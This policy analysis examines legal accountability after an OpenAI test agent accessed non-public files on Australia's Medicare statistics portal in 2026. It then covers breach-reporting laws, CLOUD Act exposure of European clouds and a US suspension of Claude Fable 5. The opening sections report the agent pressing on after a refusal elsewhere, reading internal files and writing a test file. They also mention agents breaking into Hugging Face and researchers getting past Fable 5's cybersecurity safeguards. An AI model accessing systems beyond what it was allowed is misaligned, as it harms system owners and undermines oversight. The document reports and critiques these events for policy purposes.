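New York's audit law at least makes the employer that chose the hiring software responsible. Services Australia, which runs the national health insurance programme Medicare, had no part in choosing the AI agent that opened non-public files on its statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI was testing the agent for its own purposes. Services Australia was neither a customer nor a deployer, so no contract, procurement rule or deployer's duty covered what happened.

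### Eighty-three days

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent used an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, which was still 18 June in the United States.

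The portal held aggregated statistics, not patients' records. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information or credentials, or kept access. Accounts of the agent's other activity differ. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* lists three more government bodies as possibly affected, including the health institute, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* cites officials who described the agent's dealings with three other sites as authorised access to public information. That description seems slightly too favourable, given the agent's failed attempt at the institute.

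OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, during a review of past agent runs that it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. At 2.42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived.

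The email came just under 83 days after the breach. The often-quoted figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI learned of the breach 54 days after it happened, 29 days before the email.

OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told. But the government was slow as well. The national AI plan, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, had promised "proactive steps to prepare for any potential AI-related incident", yet the report of the first such incident took nine days to be passed up from the inbox.

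### An apology to parliament

OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported, and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

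Kwon told the committee on 6 October that the company's response was "not good enough". Asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes him as saying that the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". Notifying victims was voluntary under the law at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could decide whether to tell a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

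OpenAI's appearance was largely voluntary too. An Australian committee can summon people in Australia, but it has no practical way to compel an executive in San Francisco to appear. The company explained itself to the committee, but so far it has faced only embarrassment and the prospect of new laws.

### What the law required of each party

| Party | When it knew | Its legal position |
|---|---|---|
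| OpenAI | 11 August | No Australian duty to report the breach |
| Services Australia | Email received 10 September, noticed 11 September, vulnerability confirmed 15 September | Must protect personal information, and notify people if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | Helps agencies respond, but doesn't regulate AI developers |
| AI Safety Institute | Nine days after the email | Advises and tests, but can't penalise a developer |
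| Australian Federal Police | No formal report of a crime | Can investigate offences, but opened no investigation |

If an outside firm supplied the portal's software, its duties would have come from its contract with Services Australia. The contract might have required the firm to fix a fault or help with the investigation, but the firm would have had no more control over OpenAI's agent than the agency did.

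The Privacy Act didn't require anyone to notify the public, because its data-breach scheme covers only personal information and the files apparently contained none. Even if they had contained patients' records, the duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the records and didn't know about the incident. In that case OpenAI might have broken the Act's rule against collecting personal information unlawfully or unfairly, but that rule doesn't require a company to tell the victim.

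Australia's cyber-incident laws also require the party under attack to make the report. Operators of critical infrastructure can have as little as 12 hours to report a serious incident, and many businesses must report a ransom payment within 72 hours. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who won't report the attack. In June the intruder was an agent belonging to a known company. The company kept records of what the agent had done, so it was in a much better position to report than the agency was.

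The government had paused work on ten mandatory AI guardrails six months before the breach (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). The guardrails probably would not have helped much, because they dealt mainly with relations between developers, deployers and the people on whom deployers use AI, and Services Australia was none of these.

### Intent, and an agent that isn't a person

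Unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence under Australia's Criminal Code, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The prosecution must prove that a person caused the access, intended to cause it, and knew that it was unauthorised. The Code can cover conduct abroad that has its result in Australia, so location isn't the main obstacle to prosecution.

A prosecutor would struggle to identify a person who intended the access. An OpenAI employee who started the test arguably caused it, but asking for research on medical spending isn't the same as intending a break-in. The agent was refused and carried on until it had the files, which would be good evidence of intent in a human researcher. But software isn't a person in law, so a court can't convict it or treat its "knowledge" as an employee's.

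Under the Code's special rules for companies, a court can attribute the acts of employees, agents and officers to the company, and can find that the company intended an offence because its culture tolerated lawbreaking. An "agent" here is someone who acts for the company under the law of agency, which presumably doesn't include an AI model. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to prove that the company committed the physical act, even before reaching the question of its culture.

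An offence based on recklessness would be easier to prove, but it would still require somebody to have been aware of a substantial risk. In June OpenAI could plausibly say it hadn't foreseen this, but after the Hugging Face incident in July, no developer that gives an agent internet access during a test can convincingly say the same.

HeadTopics says the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law", which goes further than the evidence. The police told the inquiry that they hadn't investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, but that doesn't show that the access was lawful. No court has considered whether an offence took place, although the difficulties over intent make a conviction unlikely.

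A civil claim for negligence wouldn't require intent. Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that a reasonable developer would have confined the agent better, and that the agency suffered a kind of loss that courts compensate. Its main loss was probably staff time. Ten analysts working for ten days at A$1,000 a day each would cost A$100,000, less than the lawsuit itself, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. A hospital whose systems stopped working because of a stray agent would have a stronger negligence claim than an agency whose files an agent had only read.

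### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Three other jurisdictions have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Threshold | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights duties | Chiefly death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same as California's |
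| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Must the developer tell a foreign victim? | No | No | No |

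California's law partly avoids the need to establish what a model intended. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

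The Medicare breach falls far short of that. It injured nobody, the damage was small, and published accounts don't suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. So the company probably didn't have to report the breach in its home state.

Suppose California lowered the threshold to include any unauthorised access to someone else's computer. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, so its report would have been due on 26 August. It emailed Services Australia 14 days later, on 9 September, California time. But the August report would have gone to Sacramento, and the law wouldn't have required anyone there to forward it to Canberra. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) links to the site's earlier report that reviewing the agents' activity was costing OpenAI over $500,000 a day, so the maximum fine would equal about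 two days of the review.

New York's 72-hour deadline would have been better, but even a duty to tell the victim within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by only 26 days, and Services Australia would still have waited 57 days. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long a developer takes to look, and a strict one gives the developer a small reason to look less hard.

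Better monitoring seems to have made more difference. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now watches models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper internet use. He said this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours the week before. This is one case, and the figure is OpenAI's own, but 48 hours is much shorter than 83 days.

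### Australia's proposed rules

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" time-bound reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

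Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the proposed scope of reporting, which covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" and possibly more. This may be too broad. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If the model misbehaved in one in a million of two billion runs, the company would have 2,000 incidents to report, most of them probably harmless events inside its own test environment. A narrower rule would require a developer to tell a system's owner and the owner's government when its agent gets into an outsider's system without permission. That rule would have covered the June breach without producing so many reports.

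The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed did harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Liability would depend on the company's precautions rather than on what the agent or an employee intended. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if its associate pays a bribe for the company's benefit, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

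The comparison is only partly encouraging. Companies and courts have some experience of what good anti-bribery procedures look like, but standards for confining an AI agent are new and still changing. A court would also have to decide who counts as the developer of a model that one company trained and another fine-tuned. If the offence requires serious harm, it might not cover the Medicare breach. Albanese called the breach minor in terms of personal privacy and didn't directly answer a journalist who asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws.

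Tougher penalties can also discourage reporting, because the developer's report would be the prosecution's best evidence. The review therefore recommends exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how Australian agencies may use what victims of cyberattacks tell them. A sensible version would prevent a prompt report from being used as evidence against the company that made it, while a company that hid the breach would still face the full penalties.

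### When developers investigate themselves

OpenAI ran the test, found the breach, judged how serious it was, and chose whom in Australia to tell and when. Critics argue that a developer shouldn't be the main witness, investigator and judge in its own case. Their argument depends on the claims that outsiders lack the evidence to check the developer's account and that the developer has an interest in making the breach sound minor.

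Outsiders have some of the evidence. Services Australia can examine its own servers, and the Signals Directorate supported a forensic investigation. But investigators can find only what reached the portal, and even that may be lost if they start late. An agency that deletes its logs after 60 days would have lost the June entries three weeks before OpenAI's email. The agent's instructions, its reasoning and anything it tried elsewhere were in OpenAI's records. Outsiders also depend on a company's records when it reports finding no breach. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach in Australia, but the committee could not check how well that search worked.

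There was also a motive to give a mild account, since OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing Australia for looser copyright rules and officials from both countries were discussing AI investment. But OpenAI admitted that the agent had read internal files and written one of its own, which made its account fairly damaging. It doesn't read like a cover-up, and the slow, clumsy notice fits Kwon's explanation about technical staff at least as well as it would fit one.

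The Australian government's account has a similar problem. Services Australia helped run the rapid review even though its own handling of the email was in question, and the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Australians therefore have two accounts of the breach, each from an organisation with its own conduct to explain. The best check on those accounts so far is the set of documents tabled in November at a senator's request.

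The most obvious defence of self-reporting is that it eventually worked. Nothing in the tabled timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the agent before OpenAI wrote, so a company that kept quiet might well have gone undetected. Lawmakers should therefore be careful not to make silence the safer choice. But disclosure depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill, and another developer with the same discretion might decide not to report an incident without anyone finding out.

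Outside investigators can supply some independence. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, examined the Hugging Face break-in and reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Outsiders with access to a developer's records can evidently establish facts that a victim can't. But Hugging Face had noticed that attack itself and made it public, so investigators knew about it. When METR's report appeared, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks, and Australia would not learn of it for another two.

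Permanent access might close that gap. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Similarly, the Australian committee advised Albanese in October to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

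Whether embedding evaluators helps much depends on the details of the arrangement. An evaluator who saw the Medicare finding on 11 August could have shortened the wait only if she had access to reviews of internal tests as well as to finished models, and was allowed to contact the victim without the company's approval. A confidentiality agreement could easily forbid that contact. If the company also pays her and can end the arrangement, she is in much the same position as New York's bias auditors.

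A state can demand better terms if it has something the developer wants. The committee suggested allowing developers to train new models in Australia only if they give its security agencies early access to those models. Australia could add a duty to report breaches as a second condition. A country where no developer wants to train models has less to bargain with, and would depend on a law in the developer's home state that counts foreign victims.

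## Microsoft's sovereign cloud and the reach of United States law

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, under oath. The senators asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. The inquiry's summary, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, records his answer as "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I can't guarantee it").

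The inquiry was at least as critical of the French state. The national health data platform, set up in 2019 partly to support research with AI, ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The health ministry said that only Microsoft met its requirements. Documents the senators obtained suggested that a French host could have met the security requirements too, at a higher price and five to eight months later. Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for two years, but it was still the host six years after the launch, and the state had planned only an interim replacement.

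### What the CLOUD Act requires

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant had no force outside the United States, and an appeals court agreed. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The act requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

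"Control" is the important word for a French customer. A parent company that can tell its French subsidiary to copy a file usually controls that file. American courts differ, however, on whether control means a legal right to the data or a practical ability to get them. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, Richard (2025) notes that the Act can also cover non-American companies that have American customers.

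A demand for a customer's files goes through four steps.

1. The investigators choose an order. To get the content of emails or documents they need a warrant, and a judge must find good reason to think the data contain evidence of a crime within American jurisdiction. Records of who wrote to whom require a court order on weaker grounds, and a subpoena is enough for a subscriber's name and payment details.
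2. The provider checks the order and can ask the investigators to approach the customer directly.
3. The provider can object in court, for instance because the order is too broad or would force it to break foreign law.
4. If the court rejects the objection, the provider must hand over the data. A secrecy order may forbid it to tell the customer.

The objection based on foreign law is weaker for France than for some other countries. The Act gives a provider 14 days to challenge an order if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and disclosure might break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies by signing an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed one, but the EU had not by the end of 2025. A provider holding French data therefore has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which the judge weighs investigators'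 need for the evidence against the foreign state's interests and can still order disclosure.

Complying with an American demand for personal data may break European law. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's demand for such data has no force in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is 4% of worldwide turnover, which for Microsoft would be over $11 billion. But if Microsoft refuses, it could face contempt proceedings in America. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's French representatives, who were asked about this kind of conflict: "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

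Richard writes that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies without a warrant. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice found this collection disproportionate and struck down the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, as it had an earlier one in 2015. A court rejected the first challenge to the current arrangement in September 2025, so a European organisation may lawfully send personal data to certified companies, including Microsoft.

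### How often American police get European data

Microsoft's main defence is that such disclosures are rare. Every six months it reports how many demands it has received from police and prosecutors worldwide for enterprise customers' data. Enterprise customers are roughly organisations that buy more than 50 user licences.

| Report | Enterprise demands, worldwide | Non-American customers whose content, stored abroad, went to American law enforcement | Of those, in the EU or EFTA |
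|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first half of 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft, second half of 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| Microsoft, first half of 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

That is two European customers in two years, one of them a contractor to the American government. Microsoft said at the hearing that no European company had been affected, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Microsoft's reports for 2024 are consistent with that statement. The contractor's case falls in the same half-year as the hearing, but the published count doesn't show which came first.

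Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* puts disclosures of foreign enterprise content at 0.008% of all the demands Microsoft receives. The percentage is small partly because the total includes demands about consumers. The table lists 14 foreign customers and 697 enterprise demands, a ratio of about one to 50. The absolute numbers are low, and they are more useful than either ratio.

Microsoft's reports on law enforcement requests also exclude national security orders. The company reports those separately, and American law allows it to publish the numbers only in broad bands. A village council with 20 licences probably doesn't count as an enterprise customer in these reports. Microsoft received 115 American warrants in the second half of 2025 for consumers' content stored outside the United States, but that total doesn't show how many concerned Europeans. The reports are good evidence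 that American police seldom take files from large European organisations, but they provide almost no evidence about American intelligence agencies, which would probably be more interested in a foreign ministry than the police would be.

### Losing an account

American law can also cut off a service without anyone asking for data. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Such sanctions forbid American companies from providing services to him. By May, Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and was using a Swiss provider.

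Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that ended with the disconnection of the sanctioned official, the court's prosecutor. This denial covers service to the court as a whole, but not the prosecutor's loss of service. Public reports don't establish whether Microsoft or the court closed his account.

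Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC, came under sanctions that August. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that he lost online accounts and the ability to pay by card overnight, and that Google confirmed to a National Assembly inquiry that he could no longer use its services, even for private purposes. The ICC has since started moving to OpenDesk, a German open-source office suite.

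It made no difference where Microsoft or Google kept these men's data. Neither a rule requiring storage in the Netherlands nor his own encryption key would have helped Khan. An order can also affect far more people than one official, as when the American government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026.

### Why a customer's own key doesn't protect a prompt

Cloud companies often respond to worries about foreign access to data by offering encryption. Meinhardt and colleagues describe Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, in which customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and can revoke access at any time, so Microsoft cannot read the stored data. This approach works well for archives but much less well for AI.

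Encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network. A language model turns text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, which doesn't produce a sensible answer if the text is encrypted. Some methods can compute on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for everyday use with large models.

Suppose a French tax office stores taxpayers' letters on Azure, encrypted with a key that never leaves its building. An American warrant for the archive would produce only unreadable files. But when a clerk uses a hosted model to summarise a letter, the office's key system has to decrypt it, and both the letter and the summary are then readable in the memory of a machine that Microsoft runs. If the service keeps prompts for 30 days to check for misuse, and the office sends 2,000 letters a day, Microsoft will hold 60,000 readable letters at any time.

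If the service keeps no prompts, a warrant for stored data would yield none. Investigators would need a wiretap order or an intelligence directive to capture the letters as they passed through. The office should therefore ask how long the provider keeps prompts, answers and search indexes, as well as who holds the key. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, told the Senate that encryption doesn't adequately protect against foreign law, because customers mostly keep their keys in the cloud too.

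Confidential computing is the industry's attempt to protect data while it is being processed. It relies on the same sealed areas of processors as hardware attestation, and the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read what is inside them. This can help the tax office if several conditions hold.

- The sealed area includes the graphics chips that run the model, and the links between chips, as well as the main processor.
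- The office's key system checks the chip's signed fingerprint of the software before it unlocks anything, and refuses if the software has changed.
- Someone the office trusts has examined the software and confirmed that it doesn't copy prompts to a log.
- Prompts and answers leave the sealed area only in encrypted form, which also rules out an ordinary misuse filter running elsewhere.
- The hardware withstands attack by whoever has physical possession of it.

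The last condition is difficult for a cloud service to meet. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secrets from the sealed areas of Intel and AMD processors with cheap devices attached to the memory. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks, but a cloud company has physical access to all its machines.

If all the conditions hold, Microsoft could truthfully tell an American court that it has only encrypted text, and the CLOUD Act doesn't itself require a provider to break encryption. The office would still depend on American chip makers for the seal, and Microsoft could still switch the machine off.

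### Three ways to buy a sovereign cloud

European governments can buy AI from an American company with a data centre in Europe, from a European company that operates American technology, or from a European host that runs its own software and an open-weight model.

| | American company's local data centre | European operator of American technology | Fully local stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Azure in France | Bleu (France), Delos (Germany) | OVHcloud with an open-weight model |
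| American order to produce data | The company must comply | Yields little if the American supplier can't reach the data | Matters only if the host is under American jurisdiction |
| American ban on supply | Service can stop at once | Existing software can keep running, but updates stop | Service continues, but new chips may not arrive |
| Main drawback | Exposure to American law | Higher cost, continued dependence on the supplier | Less choice of models, more work for the customer |

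Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a variant of the first arrangement. It is separate from Amazon's global network and operated only by staff living in the EU. But Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge its legal protection narrower than that of the partner-run clouds. If an American court can order the parent to use its control over a subsidiary, where the staff work and live creates mostly practical obstacles.

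Bleu belongs to two French companies, Orange and Capgemini, and runs Microsoft's technology. It was designed to meet SecNumCloud, ANSSI's security qualification. Besides its rules on location, SecNumCloud requires a host to be immune from non-European law and limits non-European shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together. Richard cites an estimate from the French court of auditors that a provider's qualified service costs 25% to 40% more than its unqualified one.

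The Senate inquiry still rejected Bleu as a lasting solution, saying it would keep France dependent on foreign technology and exposed to an interruption by the American suppliers. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it could no longer serve Europe. Bleu's engineers could then repair faults themselves, which would make an interruption less damaging. But no partner has yet had to do this, and maintaining millions of lines of another company's software is hard.

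A local operator also needs the model itself. If its application sends prompts to a model in another company's data centre, the text leaves the protected cloud. If the model runs inside that cloud, the text can stay there, but the operator needs the developer's permission to keep using the weights. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that German public bodies would get its models through Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. Delos runs Microsoft's technology. The operator would be German, but the model, the cloud software and probably the chips would come from American companies, and Microsoft's promise about its own code doesn't give Delos OpenAI's weights.

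Some customers go further and disconnect the cloud from the supplier's network, or even from the internet. The supplier then can't switch it off remotely or collect data from it. Intelligence agencies buy systems like this. These systems need staff on site and regular deliveries of software, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of them are.

Stacks described as fully local usually still depend on foreign technology. OVHcloud is French, and the European Central Bank chose it as the sovereign cloud provider for its digital euro project, but a host that runs a large model today almost certainly uses Nvidia's chips. SiPearl in France is designing European processors, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe chip design elsewhere as slow and uncertain. A halt in chip deliveries would keep the tax office from expanding next year, whereas an American company's suspension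 of a hosted model would stop the office from answering letters that same day.

### What the word "sovereign" sells

In a July 2026 brief for Stanford HAI, Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the main sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They found that the products can give countries more control over where data is stored and who runs the machines, but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence on these companies".

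Countries depend on each company in a different way. Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centres that a country can sometimes set up within 90 days. The researchers found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported one. A telecoms company typically owns and operates the site, so the country gains something it can physically control. But the country's engineers then write software for Nvidia's chips, and they would have to rewrite much of it to switch to a rival. Sovereign AI reportedly accounts for about $30 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 14%.

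OpenAI doesn't offer ownership of its models. Under the 18 national partnerships the researchers found, countries get local data storage, adapted versions of ChatGPT or help with data centres, but can't inspect or retrain the underlying model themselves. The company has also shelved its British data-centre project, which suggests partner governments can't count on the infrastructure either.

The brief surveys public announcements about each company's flagship products, without testing the products or reviewing the contracts, so "often" is a judgement rather than a measured frequency. Holding these products to the standard of eliminating dependence is also somewhat unfair, since most of what the smaller companies in the survey sell is built on foreign technology too. The brief recommends choosing suppliers and open-source AI in ways that widen a country's options, while keeping access to the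 best models.

### The European rules

The EU doesn't yet have a common standard for which countries' laws a cloud provider must be free from. Its cybersecurity agency has been drafting a certificate for cloud services called EUCS. At France's urging, a 2023 draft included a "high+" level based on SecNumCloud. Richard recounts that Germany moved away from the idea after Amazon announced a €7.8 billion investment in a sovereign cloud there, while American trade associations complained to Washington. Drafts since April 2024 have omitted the level. A certificate based on those drafts would cover a provider's security but not which countries' laws it must obey.

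The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, deals with part of the problem. It requires cloud companies to take measures to protect non-personal data held in the EU from unlawful access by foreign governments, and to make it easier for customers to change provider. In June 2026 the EU unveiled a Technological Sovereignty Package intended to reduce reliance on American companies, according to CIO Dive. Any legislation in the package needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have responded by expanding their sovereign products.

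France has gone further on its own, and since 2024 its law has required state bodies to protect especially sensitive data from access by non-European governments when they use a commercial cloud. As first drafted, a Senate bill would have extended this to all public data and every public buyer. According to the Assemblée nationale, the original text required contracts to exclude the application of foreign laws that reach into Europe. The Senate narrowed the bill to sensitive data, left out towns with fewer than 30,000 people, delayed the requirement until 2030 and allowed exemptions.

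The senators had good reasons for this. A general ban on American hosts could breach world trade rules on public procurement, and ANSSI said that much public data is of little interest to foreign powers. The French competition authority also warned that expensive qualifications could shut out new European companies, which the bill was meant to help. Most small towns have no professional buyer who could work out which foreign laws apply to a supplier.

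### Place and control

Critics of this approach say that data-location rules and certificates can guarantee where data is stored but not who controls it. They are plainly right about location rules. The CLOUD Act applies according to who controls the data, and Carniaux confirmed under oath that this includes data stored in France. A location rule still has some use, since it keeps the data within reach of French courts and inspectors, but it doesn't put the data beyond the reach of American ones.

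The critics are only partly right about certificates, because SecNumCloud does test ownership and legal exposure. A government that insists on it gets considerably more assurance than a French address provides. But SecNumCloud can't oblige Microsoft to keep supplying Bleu, or a model developer to leave its weights in place. Richard's report distinguishes control over data, reliable operation, and freedom from a foreign state's power to have services cut off. Existing certificates address the first two much better than the third.

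It is harder to judge whether the remaining risk justifies the cost. Microsoft points out that the CLOUD Act doesn't permit economic espionage. It has promised to contest any order to suspend its services in Europe, and to compensate customers if it discloses data in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the company remains exposed to American orders. The promises are still worth having, because a supplier that contests such orders is better than one that simply complies. But Microsoft could lose in court, and sanctions can take effect before its lawyers have filed a challenge.

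Europe claims similar powers over data. Since August 2026, EU prosecutors and judges have been able to order companies that offer services in the Union to produce electronic evidence wherever they store it. This makes it hard to argue that the CLOUD Act is illegitimate in principle. A French ministry's objection has to be that it can't vote for, lobby or effectively sue the US government, which issues the orders under that act.

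The low number of known disclosures is a reason not to move every school and town hall to an expensive cloud. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of a supplier cutting off service, which depends on American foreign policy and could affect many customers at once. In 2024 few people would have predicted that a prosecutor in The Hague would lose his email. A public body can reasonably accept the rare disclosure of routine data such as canteen menus, but it should consider how it would operate for a month without the supplier.

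The French tax office has an alternative in Nubo, the finance ministry's own cloud, which Richard associates with the SecNumCloud standard. The office could run a modest open-weight model there for letters that contain taxpayers' details, and use a stronger American model to draft general guidance. It would have to buy the chips, employ people who can run the model, and accept that some summaries would be worse. If Microsoft suspended its service, the guidance would be late, but the office could still answer its letters.

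## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The French tax office can use a recent example to plan for the loss of its American supplier. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### From the launch to the lifting

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, to vetted partners. By 12 June, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by former White House AI adviser David Sacks. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model,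 and the company refused.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter didn't give specific details of the security concern. The company disabled the models within hours.

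Anthropic had little chance of blocking only the users the order covered. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users sign up with an email address, don't state their nationality, and can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. Location would have been the wrong test anyway, since the order covered a French engineer in New York but not an American in Paris. Even a check that wrongly cleared only one in a thousand foreign users would have let 100,000 out of 100 million keep using the model without a licence.

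On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The list contained over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government trusted its users. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

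*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions of the lifting, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

### A licence requirement sent by letter

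American export rules normally list the goods and technologies that need a licence. The Commerce Department can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

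The ban on foreigners inside the United States relied on the "deemed export" rule. If an American firm shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to India, although the code never leaves California. The rule applies only when the firm releases technology or source code to a foreigner, and it doesn't cover citizens or lawful permanent residents.

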